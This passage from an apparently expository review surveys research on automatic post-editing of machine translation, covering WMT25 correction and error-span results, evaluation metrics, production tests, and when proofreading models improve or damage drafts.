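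In a sample of 50 segments, the evaluator took a median of 7.8 seconds to diagnose errors, and the proofreader took a median of 3.1 seconds to fix them. A second round that reuses the old list of errors is therefore fairly quick, but these results give little reason to run one.

### Short lists and long critiques

The form of the diagnosis may matter as well as its content. In *Feedback as an Interface* (Liu, Tomori and colleagues, 2026), seven open models translated sentences from the British and German parliaments in six language directions. Evaluators scored the drafts and usually explained the problems in prose, without an edit contract. Each model then revised its own draft.

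On average, the critique made the translations worse, lowering their reference-free xCOMET score from 83.46 to 82.13. When the translators revised a separate sample of 2,700 drafts without any critique, the score rose by 0.39. Revising on its own therefore helped slightly, but the evaluators' comments seem to have been harmful overall.

Liu and colleagues then had another model rewrite each critique in a short and a long form, keeping the score, main issue and recommendation the same. For a German sentence about heart disease, the short form listed two inaccurate phrases and recommended a revision. The long form also described what the translation got right and discussed each phrase in detail. Revisions based on short critiques averaged 83.30, compared with 80.67 for long ones, and they scored higher for every translator in every language direction.

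The true difference may be smaller, because even lightly rewording the critiques lowered scores by 1.87 points. When the evaluators wrote both versions themselves, compact lists of errors still led to scores 1.15 points higher than long explanations did. All the models were fairly small, with at most 27 billion parameters, and stronger ones might handle long critiques better.

According to *LangMark* (2025), Dayeon Ki and Marine Carpuat showed in 2024 that error annotations improved corrections by both prompted and specially trained models. But in WMT25's correction task, a baseline that repaired errors marked by a neural metric did not improve translations on average. Both results could be right if the benefit depends on how accurate the annotations are.

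### How good is the diagnosis?

Entrants in a WMT25 task marked errors in translations from English, Czech and Japanese. Lavie and colleagues compared the entrants' marks with a human annotator's, character by character.

Suppose a human marks "I" and "Spanish" in the Italian draft as major errors, which is 8 characters, and an evaluator marks "speak Spanish" as one major error, which is 13. They have 7 characters in common. Precision, the share of the evaluator's marks that are right, is 7/13, or 54%. Recall, the share of the human's marks that the evaluator found, is 7/8, or 88%. The F1 score combines the two:

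F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 67%

If the evaluator had labeled the error minor, it would have received half credit for those 7 characters and an F1 of 33%. Lavie and colleagues calculated the official F1 from the pooled characters of all segments in a language pair, a method called micro-averaging.

The best submission was GemSpanEval, a version of Gemma 3 27B that Google had trained on earlier human annotations. It averaged 13.5% over 16 language pairs. The second set of human annotations, which covers 14 of those pairs, was scored against the first. Its published average is 47.5%, but the 14 individual scores average 40.0%. GemSpanEval averages 13.0% on the same 14 pairs, so by either figure the second set scored at least three times as high.

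This comparison may overstate how well humans agree. Perrella and colleagues note that nobody can be sure two different people made the two sets of annotations, and a person is likely to agree with their own earlier marks. The human scores also vary by language pair, from 12% for English-Japanese to 93% for English-Maasai. In Maasai, annotators often marked an entire segment as wrong, which makes agreement easy. In Japanese, the AIP submission scored 10.1%, close to the 12.0% for the second human set. When people agree so little about where the errors are, a low score is weak evidence that a model is bad at finding them.

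Perrella and colleagues also criticized the measure. Because it counts characters, a long error affects the result more than a short one. In the Italian example, the evaluator missed the wrong speaker completely, but that error was only one of the eight characters to be found. The measure they recommend gives every error the same weight, with partial credit when two marks overlap. By that measure, the evaluator found one of the two errors, so recall drops from 88% to 50% and F1 from 67% to 52%.

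The method of averaging can change the ranking even more. WMT25 also published macro-averages, which are the mean of the F1 scores for individual segments. By that method, AIP came first with 30.3%, ahead of GemSpanEval at 13.5%. But many segments contain no errors, and an evaluator gets a perfect score on each of those if it marks nothing. Perrella and colleagues showed that this rewards evaluators for missing errors. When they randomly deleted some of an evaluator's marks, its macro-average rose but its micro-average fell.

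Perrella and colleagues then re-ranked 13 evaluators on two WMT25 language pairs, English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese. One version of AutoLQA, from the translation company Phrase, came first by macro-average and last by the recommended measure. A version of AIP moved from twelfth under WMT25's official measure to sixth under the recommended one. Qwen3 235B, an open model that they had simply prompted to find errors, now ranked first, with an F1 of 22.4%.

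For a two-stage system, precision and recall may be more useful than the ranking. Qwen3 235B had a recall of 31.5% but a precision of only 17.4%, so a proofreader that followed its error list would often edit text that the human annotator considered correct. The higher-ranked version of AIP had a precision of 37.3% and a recall of 12.0%, so its list would lead to fewer needless changes but leave most of the errors in place.

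The gap between models and people is much smaller on some older tests. Perrella and colleagues used four sets of translations from 2022 and 2023, each annotated by three people. When they used one person's annotations as the standard, the better of the other two people scored 43.6% for English to German in 2022, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 31.1%. For English to Chinese, the best person and the best model both scored about 30%. These annotations were public before the models came out, so some may have been in the training data.

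Human annotators also miss many errors, which makes the models look less precise than they are. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), highly skilled professional translators found 90% of the errors that WMT's annotators had marked. WMT's annotators had marked only 21% of the errors the professionals found, while two automatic evaluators, one of them GEMBA-MQM with GPT-4o, found between 33% and 44%. Some of the models' apparent false alarms in WMT25 may therefore be real errors that the human annotator missed.

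WMT (2026) added a simpler form of diagnosis to its 2026 competition, in which an evaluator only decides whether a segment is free of errors. A two-stage system makes the same decision first, because if it lists no errors, the proofreader leaves the draft unchanged.

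## How much does a second model improve a translation?

The measured improvement depends on what the corrected translation is compared with. In an invented example, a weak model's draft scores 70 out of 100 and a strong model's correction scores 82, a gain of 12 points. If the strong model scores 83 when it translates the source by itself, the draft contributed nothing, and the developer would do better to use the strong model as the translator. If the weak model can reach 79 by revising its own draft, 9 of the 12 points came from having a second pass and only 3 from having a second model.

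Someone deciding whether to pay for another pass on an existing translation needs only the comparison with the draft. A developer choosing models also needs the other two comparisons. Without a fresh translation by the proofreader to compare against, the gain may come from the proofreader being a better translator than the model that wrote the draft. This could explain part of the gain in Wang and Wu's Amazon experiment, where newer models corrected drafts from the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

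### Good drafts and weaker proofreaders

The same proofreading result can be a large gain or a loss, depending on the baseline. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot, 2026) mainly studies how literal translations are, but its data provide two baselines, the draft's score and a fresh translation by each proofreading model. People had translated 960 English segments into 54 languages and regional varieties. Models corrected these translations and, in a separate test, translated the English segments from scratch. The scores come from MetricX-24, a neural metric that runs from 0 (best) to 25 (worst). The human drafts scored 3.015.

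| Model | Translating alone | Correcting the human draft |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B, with reasoning | 10.519 | 5.071 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.266 | 3.284 |
| Qwen3 32B | 6.645 | 3.255 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 4.984 | 3.138 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.581 | 2.898 |
| Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning | 3.320 | 2.762 |

Qwen3 8B scored about 5 points higher when correcting human drafts than when translating from scratch, but its corrected versions were still worse than the original drafts. Only Gemma 4 31B improved on the human drafts. With reasoning, its corrections scored 0.253 points higher than the drafts and 0.558 points higher than its own translations from scratch.

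However, the metric compared each text with a human-edited version of the same draft, and the editors had left 57% of the segments unchanged on average. This favours any text that stays close to the draft, so the fresh translations' scores are probably too low. It also makes the drafts hard to beat, so Gemma's improvement over them is more convincing.

Marmonier and colleagues also asked models to write two to five versions of their own translation, each better than the last. Gemma 4 31B with reasoning improved from 3.502 in the first version to 3.353 in the second, but its ordinary single translation scored 3.320, so the second version brought no benefit. The scores of later versions are hard to interpret. Qwen3 8B seems to improve greatly, from 7.734 in the first version to 4.727 in the fifth, but the models produced 283,021 first versions and only 65,277 fifth versions, which may come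 from easier segments.

### The WMT25 correction task

For the WMT25 correction task, Lavie and colleagues selected 6,000 segments, 1,000 each for translation from English into Czech, Icelandic, Japanese, Russian, Ukrainian and Chinese. Language models had written most of the draft translations. The sample covered the whole range of quality, though most drafts already scored fairly well. Teams received the source, the draft, a quality score and a list of suspected errors.

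Three teams submitted six systems, and the organisers added two baselines that used Gemma 3 27B. One baseline ignored the draft and translated the source from scratch. The other repaired errors that xCOMET-XL had marked. The main measure was ΔCOMET, the gain in COMETKiwi:

ΔCOMET = COMETKiwi(source, correction) − COMETKiwi(source, draft)

A program that returned every draft unchanged would score exactly 0. The organisers also reported the gain-to-edit ratio:

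Gain-to-edit ratio = ΔCOMET / TER(correction, draft)

Suppose a light edit gains 0.06 with a TER of 0.10, while a rewrite of the same draft gains 0.08 with a TER of 0.60 (again, invented figures). The ratio of gain to TER is 0.6 for the light edit and 0.13 for the rewrite. The rewrite is still the better translation, and a reader who will never see the draft has no reason to prefer the light edit. The ratio matters more when a person has to check every change.

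The results were poor. All figures in the table below are averages over the six language pairs. BLEURT is a neural metric that compares a translation with a reference, and chrF++ counts the characters and words the two share. For Japanese and Chinese, the organisers used chrF, which counts only characters.

| System | Method | ΔCOMET | Gain-to-edit ratio | Change in BLEURT | Change in chrF++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
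| SurreyPAI-S1 | Chooses one of six models to retranslate | +0.020 | 0.016 | +0.010 | −0.577 |
| Phrase-S1 | Improves fluency in steps | +0.003 | 0.006 | −0.011 | +1.066 |
| Baseline-S2 | Repairs marked errors | 0.000 | −0.001 | −0.004 | −0.348 |
| Baseline-S1 | Translates from scratch | 0.000 | 0.000 | +0.003 | +3.670 |
| Pacifico | Explains errors, then corrects | −0.006 | −0.033 | −0.024 | −1.374 |
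| Phrase-S3 | Corrects errors only | −0.006 | −0.025 | −0.118 | +1.226 |
| Phrase-S2 | Improves fluency | −0.010 | −0.024 | −0.116 | −0.184 |
| SurreyPAI-S2 | Blanks out marked words and refills them | −0.011 | −0.007 | −0.011 | −4.851 |

Only two of the six submissions improved the drafts on average, and only the winner, SurreyPAI-S1, did so in every language pair. Its method was closer to finding a better translator than to proofreading, because it used the supplied quality score to choose one of six open models, which then retranslated the segment using the error information.

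Baseline-S1 also retranslated everything and gained nothing, so retranslation alone doesn't explain the win. The difference could come from better models for each language, from the error information, or from both. To tell which, the organisers would have needed scores for the same six models translating without any information about the draft.

The bottom half of the table shows a flaw in the gain-to-edit ratio. SurreyPAI-S2 did nearly twice as much damage as Pacifico, but its ratio looks better because it is closer to zero. The ratio divides the change in quality by the number of edits, so for the same loss in quality, a system that makes more edits gets a better ratio.

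The ratios also give a rough idea of how much each system changed. Dividing the winner's average gain by its average ratio gives a TER of about 1.25, which means more edits than there are words in the draft. The same calculation gives about 0.5 for Phrase-S1 and about 1.6 for SurreyPAI-S2, even though SurreyPAI-S2 was only supposed to fill in blanks. A few very long or broken outputs may have inflated these averages, and the published figures are too heavily rounded for a more exact estimate.

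### Is a gain of 0.020 large enough to notice?

Lavie and colleagues estimated that a COMETKiwi gap of 0.0046 between two translation systems gives 80% confidence that the metric difference is statistically significant, but a gap of 0.048 is needed for 80% confidence that human ratings would also differ significantly. The winner's gain of 0.020 is well above the first threshold but less than half the second, so it is probably a real difference in the metric that people might not see. Even the winner's largest gain, 0.037 in Icelandic, is below 0.048. These thresholds come from comparisons between whole translation systems, so they are only a rough guide to corrections.

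The organisers also divided the test into 160 overlapping batches, and SurreyPAI-S1 came first in 157 of them. It beat the other entries consistently, but these rankings don't show whether the improvement is big enough to matter.

The reference-based metrics are inconclusive. BLEURT rose by 0.010 for the winner, which is consistent with COMETKiwi, and by 0.003 for Baseline-S1. The chrF++ column is weak evidence because some of its figures look wrong. The winner's change is exactly 0.000 in five of the six language pairs, which is hardly possible for a system that retranslates text, and Pacifico's score fell by almost 43 points in Russian while rising in the other five languages.

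Poor drafts leave more room for improvement. Five of the six submissions improved the Icelandic drafts, many of which were weak, but only the winner improved the Japanese ones. Lavie and colleagues see a recurring pattern as translation technology changes. Neural correctors improved the output of older statistical systems but at first struggled with neural drafts. Language models could then improve neural drafts, but they now struggle with drafts from other language models. Even neural drafts can be hard to improve. Of the models tested on *LangMark*, a collection of human corrections, only GPT-4o improved them. WMT didn't include a correction task in 2026, so it has no newer results on this task.

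### What the entrants found

A small human evaluation suggests that the official scores underrate at least one submission. *CUNI and Phrase at WMT25 MT Evaluation Task* (Hrabal, Glembek and colleagues, 2025) describes how the translation company Phrase used OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The team ignored the supplied error information because they thought it was too noisy. They tried four prompts on the development data (practice material released before the test) and measured quality with a version of COMET that doesn't use reference translations. Their ratios are multiplied by 100 here because they expressed TER as a percentage.

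| Instruction | Gain | TER | Gain-to-edit ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct errors only | 0.026 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Improve accuracy | 0.024 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Improve fluency | 0.050 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Improve fluency in steps | 0.043 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

The model edited more when told to correct only errors than when told to improve accuracy. This may be because the accuracy prompt also included an instruction to make as few edits as possible, while the errors-only prompt just ruled out changes based on taste. The fluency prompts raised scores the most, perhaps because the drafts were accurate but awkward, or because the metric gives fluent text higher scores.

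Phrase submitted the version with steps, which gained 0.043 on the development data but only 0.018 on the full test by the same metric. In the official scoring, it gained 0.003. Hrabal and colleagues say the official metric uses references, and that they have no good explanation for the gap between the two metrics' results. Lavie and colleagues, however, identify the official metric as COMETKiwi, which doesn't use references. The cause may be that two versions of COMET score these texts differently.

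An annotator then compared 50 English-to-Czech drafts with their corrections, without knowing which was which. The annotator preferred the correction 31 times and the draft 9 times, with 10 ties. The average rating rose from 7.50 to 8.48 out of 10. That is a much clearer improvement than the official gain of 0.003 for Czech. However, it reflects one person's opinion in one language. The team had also excluded segments that the model barely changed, so the average gain over all segments should be smaller.

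The Pacifico team's system, described in Sharma (2025), *Quality-Informed Segment-Level Error Correction Using Natural Language Explanations*, uses xTower to explain the errors in a draft and Gemini 1.5 Pro to correct the draft using that explanation. Sharma calls the results promising in the abstract, especially for small edits, but by the official scores the corrections made translations worse on average and improved them only in Icelandic. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that long critiques can lead to worse revisions, although the competition didn't include a test of Gemini without the explanations.

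### A test on commercial translations

The best evidence that a draft can help a strong proofreader comes from the translation company Welocalize. In *AI Post-Editing in Production*, Nunziatini and Speroni (2026) compared five systems on English texts that the company's clients needed translated into ten languages. The texts included marketing copy, customer support pages and documents about medical devices. One system used a language model to correct drafts from Google Translate, and another used the same model to translate directly from the source. Nunziatini and Speroni also scored the uncorrected Google drafts, so the corrected translations can be compared with both the drafts and the model's own translations.

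The language model received style guides and relevant examples of earlier human-approved translations, both when it corrected drafts and when it translated directly. Google Translate and its competitor DeepL received neither. Comparing the corrected translation with the untouched draft therefore measures the combined effect of the model and the client's materials. The comparison between correcting and translating directly is fairer, because both use the same model and materials and differ mainly in whether there is a draft.

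The fifth system followed the company's normal production process. It started with old translations of identical or similar sentences where these existed, and used machine translation for the rest. The language model then corrected everything except the exact matches.

Professional translators assessed a sample of 6,618 source segments without knowing which system had produced each version. They marked errors and sorted the five versions into three ranks, with ties allowed.

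| System | Ranked first | Share of all errors | Share of major and critical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google draft, corrected | 57% | 15.8% | 13.7% |
| Production process, corrected | 47% | 19.1% | 21.7% |
| Google draft, untouched | 44% | 20.4% | 20.1% |
| Language model alone | 41% | 21.1% | 19.7% |
| DeepL | 38% | 23.6% | 25.0% |

The corrected Google drafts had about 23% fewer errors than the uncorrected ones and 25% fewer than the language model's direct translations. Counting only major and critical errors, the reductions were about 32% and 30%. The language model did no better than Google Translate on its own, so the improvement didn't come just from a strong translator replacing a weak one.

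The breakdown by error type helps to explain why. Terminology accounted for about 60% of the net reduction in errors from the untouched to the corrected Google drafts. A client's approved translations should help most with terminology, and Google Translate didn't have them. The language model had them when it translated directly, and it made fewer terminology errors than Google Translate but more errors of accuracy and fluency. Starting from a draft seems to have prevented many of these. Correction also introduced some problems, since "design" errors, which concern layout and formatting, rose from 0.8% of the errors in the Google drafts to 4.5% of the smaller total in the corrected drafts.

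The corrected drafts had two passes, while the direct translations had only one. A comparison with the language model revising its own translation is still missing. That revision might have closed some of the gap, and then the important factor would be the second pass rather than Google's draft.

The quality of the draft also mattered. In the production process, the 19% of segments that started from old translations of similar but not identical sentences contained 33% of the severe errors. An old translation can be fluent and correct for a slightly different source sentence, which makes its errors easy to miss. Nunziatini and Speroni suggest filtering out such drafts or giving the model different instructions for them.

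The gain looked larger on automatic metrics than in the translators' judgments. The corrected Google drafts needed edits equal to 12% of the text to match the human version, compared with 21% for the untouched drafts and 20% for direct translation. But the human versions were edited translations. If the editors had started from text produced by a process similar to one being tested, edit distance would favour that process. This may be why the production system, which reuses exact matches from old translations, came first on edit distance but second with the human judges.

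Welocalize was testing its own product, and Nunziatini and Speroni don't name the language model or report how often the translators agreed. But the blind ranking and the similar results across ten languages make the main finding fairly credible. The extra cost is small. Direct translation cost about $0.40 per 600 segments and Google Translate about $1.00, so the combination probably costs around $1.40, or somewhat more because the model also has to read the draft.

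### Giving the proofreader the whole document

A proofreading model that sees only one segment can't determine whether two characters speak formally to each other. *Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tests whether the full document helps. Models corrected English-to-Korean translations of news, literary and social media texts, first with only the segment and then with the complete source and draft documents added to the prompt.

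Three professional translators ranked five versions of 886 segments, with lower ranks being better. GPT-4o-mini, a small and inexpensive OpenAI model, made the corrections.

| Version | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Corrected with the document | 2.22 |
| Corrected without the document | 2.39 |
| Corrected by a person | 2.58 |
| Human reference | 3.32 |
| Initial translation | 4.49 |

Using the document improved the average rank by 0.17, just under the 0.19 needed for statistical significance. Correction itself improved it by about two ranks. By the same threshold, the version made with the document was significantly better than the human correction, although Kim and Kim describe the two as comparable.

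It isn't entirely clear whether the model was correcting a machine translation or a human one. Kim and Kim describe the initial text as a machine translation, but call the lowest-ranked version "Human Translation" when they discuss the results. They also didn't ask the translators to rank a fresh translation by GPT-4o-mini, so the model might have done equally well without a draft. It did keep most of the draft's wording, since the TER between the draft and the correction was 24% without the document and 29% with it.

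COMET scores did not reflect most of this improvement. Against the human reference, the initial translation scored 0.84, the correction made without the full document scored 0.86, and the correction made with it scored 0.84. A developer relying on COMET would have concluded that correcting with the full document did not improve the translation, although the translators ranked that version first.

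Context sometimes led to a better choice. For the sentence "What did you plan on using this time?", GPT-4o-mini or one of the other models wrote the Korean for "planning to do" when given only the segment. With the document, the correction had "planning to use" and a more casual tone that suited the conversation.

Including the document increased the average number of tokens (short pieces of text) that GPT-4o-mini processed per segment from 284 to about 15,700. The cost rose about 44-fold, and the average time doubled from 1.8 to 3.6 seconds. A developer could reduce the cost by correcting several segments at once or including only the relevant passages, instead of sending the whole document again for every segment.

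Giving the two open models the document made their output much worse. COMET fell from 0.81 to 0.65 for Qwen2.5 32B and from 0.81 to 0.60 for Llama 3 8B, which doesn't officially support Korean and can read only about 8,000 tokens. In one failed correction, a model replaced the headline "A final push for female equality" with two sentences about a World Bank strategy, copied from elsewhere in the document. Such outputs still scored about 0.78 on COMET. The models were fairly old and the prompt was simple, so newer models or better prompts might make better use of context. Training can also help, since the proofreader trained on whole documents handled German pronouns well.

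### Helping a professional translator

Many translations go to a human editor in the end. For these, a second model is useful if it saves the editor time or improves the final text, compared with the editor working without help. *Smarter edits?* (van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) found neither benefit in an experiment with eight professional translators.

Each translator edited eight English-to-Dutch machine translations of about 200 words, four from news and four from biomedical texts. They edited two texts in each of four conditions:

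- no assistance
- highlights over errors found by xCOMET-XXL
- highlights over words that an automatic proofreader had changed
- the same highlights with the proofreader's suggested replacements, which the translator could accept with a click

The order varied so that difficult texts wouldn't always fall in the same condition. xTower wrote the drafts and also proposed the corrections, using errors marked by xCOMET. It was therefore refining its own translations with outside error detection, and a stronger second model might have proposed better corrections.

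Average speed and quality barely differed between the conditions, and neither difference was statistically significant. With only eight people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Individual results varied widely. One translator worked much faster with highlights and suggestions, while another slowed considerably with the proofreader's highlights.

The translators' impressions were more favourable than the measurements. Six of the eight thought the suggestions had made them faster, and seven thought the suggestions had improved quality. They accepted 49% of the suggestions on average, with individual rates from 27% to 77%. Highlights without suggestions were less popular, and three translators said they lost time on incorrect ones.

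Assistance did seem to help with serious errors. Before the experiment, van Tellingen and colleagues had planted two critical errors in each text, such as a missing negation or a serious omission. Without assistance, the translators fixed 62.5% of them. They fixed 90.6% with either kind of highlight and 84.4% with suggestions. The design implies 32 planted errors per condition, so these figures correspond to 20, 29 and 27 errors. (The paper gives larger counts, but they don't match its percentages.)

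In normal use, the benefit would be smaller. xCOMET found only 11 of the 16 planted errors and xTower only 10, so the researchers marked the rest by hand before the translators saw the texts. If translators fix 90.6% of highlighted errors and 62.5% of the others, highlighting 10 or 11 of the 16 errors would raise the overall correction rate to about 80%. The actual rate may be lower, because editors who rely on highlights could pay less attention to unhighlighted words.

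## When does proofreading make a translation worse?

Four of the six systems entered in WMT25's correction task lowered the average quality of the drafts. A proofreader has to decide whether to change each segment and, if so, what to change it to. Either decision can be wrong, and the overall effect also depends on how many of the drafts were already faulty.

### The break-even point

A proofreader can fix an error or miss it, which is called under-editing, and can also keep a good segment good or damage it. Over-editing, which means changing a segment that was already good, causes damage only when the new wording is worse, since the result can also be a different good sentence.

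Suppose a proofreader fixes half of the faulty segments and damages a tenth of the good ones. The table shows its effect on two invented batches of 1,000 segments.

| Outcome | 200 faulty segments | 100 faulty segments |
|---|---|---|
| Error fixed | 100 | 50 |
| Error missed | 100 | 50 |
| Good text kept | 720 | 810 |
| Good text damaged | 80 | 90 |
| Net change in good segments | +20 | −40 |

The proofreader is equally skilled in both cases, but the second batch has fewer errors to fix and more good text to damage. The same way of editing therefore produces a small gain in the first batch and a loss in the second.

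To find the break-even point, let *p* be the share of segments that are faulty, *f* the share of faulty segments that the proofreader fixes, and *d* the share of good segments that it damages. The net gain per segment is

gain = *p* × *f* − (1 − *p*) × *d*

which is zero when

*p* = *d* / (*f* + *d*) = 0.1 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 1/6

This proofreader therefore helps only if more than one segment in six is faulty. The better the translator, the fewer good segments a proofreader can damage and still improve the translation overall. If one segment in ten is faulty and the proofreader still fixes half of those, it must damage fewer than 5.6% of the good ones. If one in fifty is faulty, the limit is about 1%. In practice the limit may be lower, because the errors that a good translator leaves are probably harder to find, which lowers *f*.

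The formula gives every fix and every damaged segment equal weight. If the average damaged segment mattered twice as much as the average fix, the break-even point would rise from one in six to two in seven. It would fall if the proofreader mostly corrected wrong facts and the damage was mostly clumsy phrasing.

### Cautious and aggressive proofreaders

*LangMark* tests proofreaders on drafts that are already strong. It contains 206,983 sets, each with an English source text, a machine-translated draft and a professional linguist's edit of that draft. The target languages are Brazilian Portuguese, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Russian and Spanish. The texts are marketing documents from the software company Smartsheet, and the drafts come from a translation system adapted to that company's material. In Italian, this system's output was much closer to the linguists' versions than Google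 Translate's output was.

Many of the remaining errors depend on context. One German draft translated "pitch", meaning a business presentation, as the word for tar. A Spanish draft translated "our people", meaning a company's staff, as a nation or community. A proofreader has to notice, often from just a few words, that a fluent, ordinary translation is wrong for this document.

Each model received the source, the draft and 20 similar English segments with their edited translations. The prompt allowed the model to leave the draft unchanged. The table below is calculated from the published chrF scores, which compare the proofreader's text with the linguist's edit.

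| Proofreader | Languages improved, out of 7 | Average change in chrF |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 | +0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4 | +0.52 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4 | +0.17 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | −1.29 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1 | −1.73 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 | −2.02 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | −2.66 |

The paper slightly understates the other models' results when it concludes that only GPT-4o improved the drafts, since three others each improved the drafts in four languages. But the gains are small, and more than half of GPT-4o's gain comes from Japanese.

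All the models made fewer edits than the linguists, and Gemini 1.5 Flash made the fewest. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came closest to the linguists' number but had the worst scores, so editing about as often as a professional doesn't guarantee a good score.

*LangMark* also reports precision and recall over whole segments, to show whether the models changed the same segments as the linguists. GPT-4o had high precision and low recall, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the reverse. Neither measure depends on what the model wrote, so a proofreader that replaced "tar" with "football field" would get full credit for changing the right segment.

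Adding examples of earlier edits to the prompt raised GPT-4o's average gain from 0.45 to 0.85 points but increased Claude 3.5 Sonnet's loss from 1.98 to 2.66.

These scores probably exaggerate the damage because comparing a translation with an edited draft favours proofreaders that change little, as it did in Marmonier and colleagues' tests. The models are also old, and Gemma 4 31B's success in those more recent tests suggests that a newer model can sometimes improve even good drafts.

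### Small proofreaders for Sinhala

Proofreading can move a draft further from a professional's version even in languages with less training data, where drafts tend to be worse and a proofreader should have more to fix. In *Confident but Wrong*, Wijesiri, de Silva and colleagues (2026) used drafts and professional edits to train small models to correct translations from English into Sinhala, one of Sri Lanka's official languages. Literary texts were the hardest, and the models' corrected versions of them were further from the professionals' versions than the original Google Translate drafts were.

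Gemma 3 and NLLB-600M, a small translation model from Meta, failed in different ways. In a sample of 200 literary segments, Gemma 3 copied 71.5% of the drafts unchanged, and only 4.0% of its outputs matched the human edit exactly. NLLB copied fewer drafts (48.0%), but only 2.5% of its outputs matched, and its additional edits mostly made the drafts worse. On the full literary test, NLLB raised TER, the distance from the professional's version in percent, by 5.80 points, while the smallest Gemma model raised it by 0.87.

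The paper is inconsistent about how many of the 200 drafts needed editing. According to one passage, all of them did, but a later test includes 54 that didn't. If 54 is right, Gemma left at least 89 of the 146 faulty drafts (61%) unchanged, even assuming it copied all 54 of the others.

### Holding the proofreader back

When a model trained to proofread makes drafts worse, it may have learned nothing useful, or it may be making good edits along with too many bad ones. Wijesiri and colleagues told these cases apart using constrained decoding, which makes editing progressively harder without retraining the model.

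A language model writes one token at a time, and gives each possible next token a probability. The test lowers the probability of any token that does not appear in the nearby part of the draft:

new score = probability × exp(−λ)

Tokens from the draft keep their original score. At λ = 0 the model edits freely, and at high values of λ it has to copy the draft.

Suppose the model gives a new word a probability of 0.6 and the draft's word 0.3. Without a penalty, it makes the change. At λ = 1, the new word's score drops to about 0.22, so the draft's word stays. If the probabilities had been 0.9 and 0.05, the new word would score about 0.33 and still replace the draft's word. A moderate penalty therefore first removes the edits the model is less confident about.

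The researchers then measured TER at different penalties. If some amount of editing gives a lower TER than copying the draft, the model has learned some useful corrections. If TER keeps falling until the model copies everything, its edits make the draft worse on average.

The table shows results for the smallest Gemma model. The last column uses the best of several penalties, so very small gains in it could be luck.

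| Text and source of the draft | TER of the draft | TER after free editing | Lowest TER with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinhala literature, Google Translate | 25.0 | 25.8 | 25.0 |
| Sinhala news, Google Translate | 7.9 | 7.9 | 8.1 |
| Sinhala Wikipedia, Google Translate | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.5 |
| Sinhala maths and health, Google Translate | 24.3 | 25.0 | 24.1 |
| Sinhala web text, weaker NLLB system | 59.2 | 56.9 | 55.2 |
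| Marathi, WMT22 drafts | 22.9 | 22.2 | 21.7 |
| Tamil news, Google Translate | 20.6 | 21.8 | 20.7 |
| Tamil news, weaker NLLB system | 47.5 | 50.9 | 47.7 |

Free editing improved the weak Sinhala drafts, but restrained editing improved them more. Free editing made the maths and health texts worse, while editing with a moderate penalty improved them slightly, so some of the edits were worth keeping. The literary drafts were best left unedited.

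Draft quality doesn't fully explain when editing helps. The Marathi drafts were about as far from the human edits as the literary Sinhala ones, yet editing improved the Marathi drafts. Sinhala news had by far the best drafts, and editing did them no harm. In Tamil, even the weak drafts didn't improve at any penalty. (Wijesiri and colleagues contrast this with the better Tamil drafts because TER was lowest at a moderate penalty, but that score was still slightly above the score of the untouched drafts.) The break-even formula allows for these differences, since *f* and *d* can change with the text and the language.

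Wijesiri and colleagues suspect that the professional edits were inconsistent. Editors could make stylistic changes as well as corrections, and a model can't learn a rule from editors who change a phrase in one sentence and leave it in the next. About half of the literary edits were stylistic. But the share was almost the same for Wikipedia, where the proofreading model did better, and removing the stylistic edits from the literary training data did not help. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect.

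For these small models, confidence was almost useless as a guide to when to edit. Two versions of the test tried to keep only the confident edits by relaxing the penalty according to the model's confidence. On literature, both did worse than applying the same penalty to every token. New tokens that matched the human edit had an average probability of 0.81, and those that didn't had 0.80. Tokens that the model copied but should have changed had an average probability of 0.95, the same as those it was right to copy.

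### Asking a stronger model whether to edit

The same study tested GPT-5.2, which is newer than any model in LangMark but no longer current. The model first marked each of the 200 literary drafts EDIT or KEEP, then corrected the ones it had marked EDIT. Its instructions were to choose EDIT only for genuine errors, such as a wrong meaning or an ungrammatical form.

| | GPT-5.2 chose EDIT | GPT-5.2 chose KEEP |
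|---|---|---|
| Draft needed editing | 144 | 2 |
| Draft did not need editing | 48 | 6 |

GPT-5.2 chose EDIT for 192 of the 200 drafts. Its decisions were right 75% of the time, but always choosing EDIT would have been right 73% of the time. Its corrections raised TER from 28.8 to 36.8.

Because 73% of the drafts needed editing, even a fairly careless proofreader should have been well above its break-even point. Editing the wrong drafts is therefore unlikely to be the whole problem. Either many of GPT-5.2's replacements were poor, or good ones scored badly on TER because they differed from the professional's wording. Nobody compared the texts by hand, so it isn't clear which explanation is right. Some of the 48 apparent false alarms could also be real errors that the professional missed.

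Examples were of limited help to GPT-5.2. With five fixed examples, two of which showed a draft left unchanged, TER was 34.9, compared with 37.5 when the model corrected every draft without examples. With five examples chosen for their similarity to the source, TER was 37.9, the worst result. The prompt with those examples included an instruction to follow the editor's style, so GPT-5.2 may have imitated optional changes.

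### Detecting error-free segments

A separate model can first filter out drafts that seem good, so that the proofreader receives only the rest. In the invented batch with 100 faulty segments, proofreading everything caused a net loss of 40. Suppose a detector instead sends the proofreader 60 of the faulty segments and 90 of the 900 good ones. If the proofreader fixes half of those 60 and damages a tenth of those 90, it makes 30 fixes and damages 9 segments, a net gain of 21. The result improves without a more skilled proofreader because 40% of the segments it receives are now faulty, up from 10%.

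The new detection task at WMT26 (2026) tests this first decision, and entrants can't use a reference translation. A segment counts as error-free if human annotators marked no errors in it and scored it at least 85 out of 100. The standard is strict because errors include problems of style, tone or local format, and failures to follow an instruction supplied with the text.

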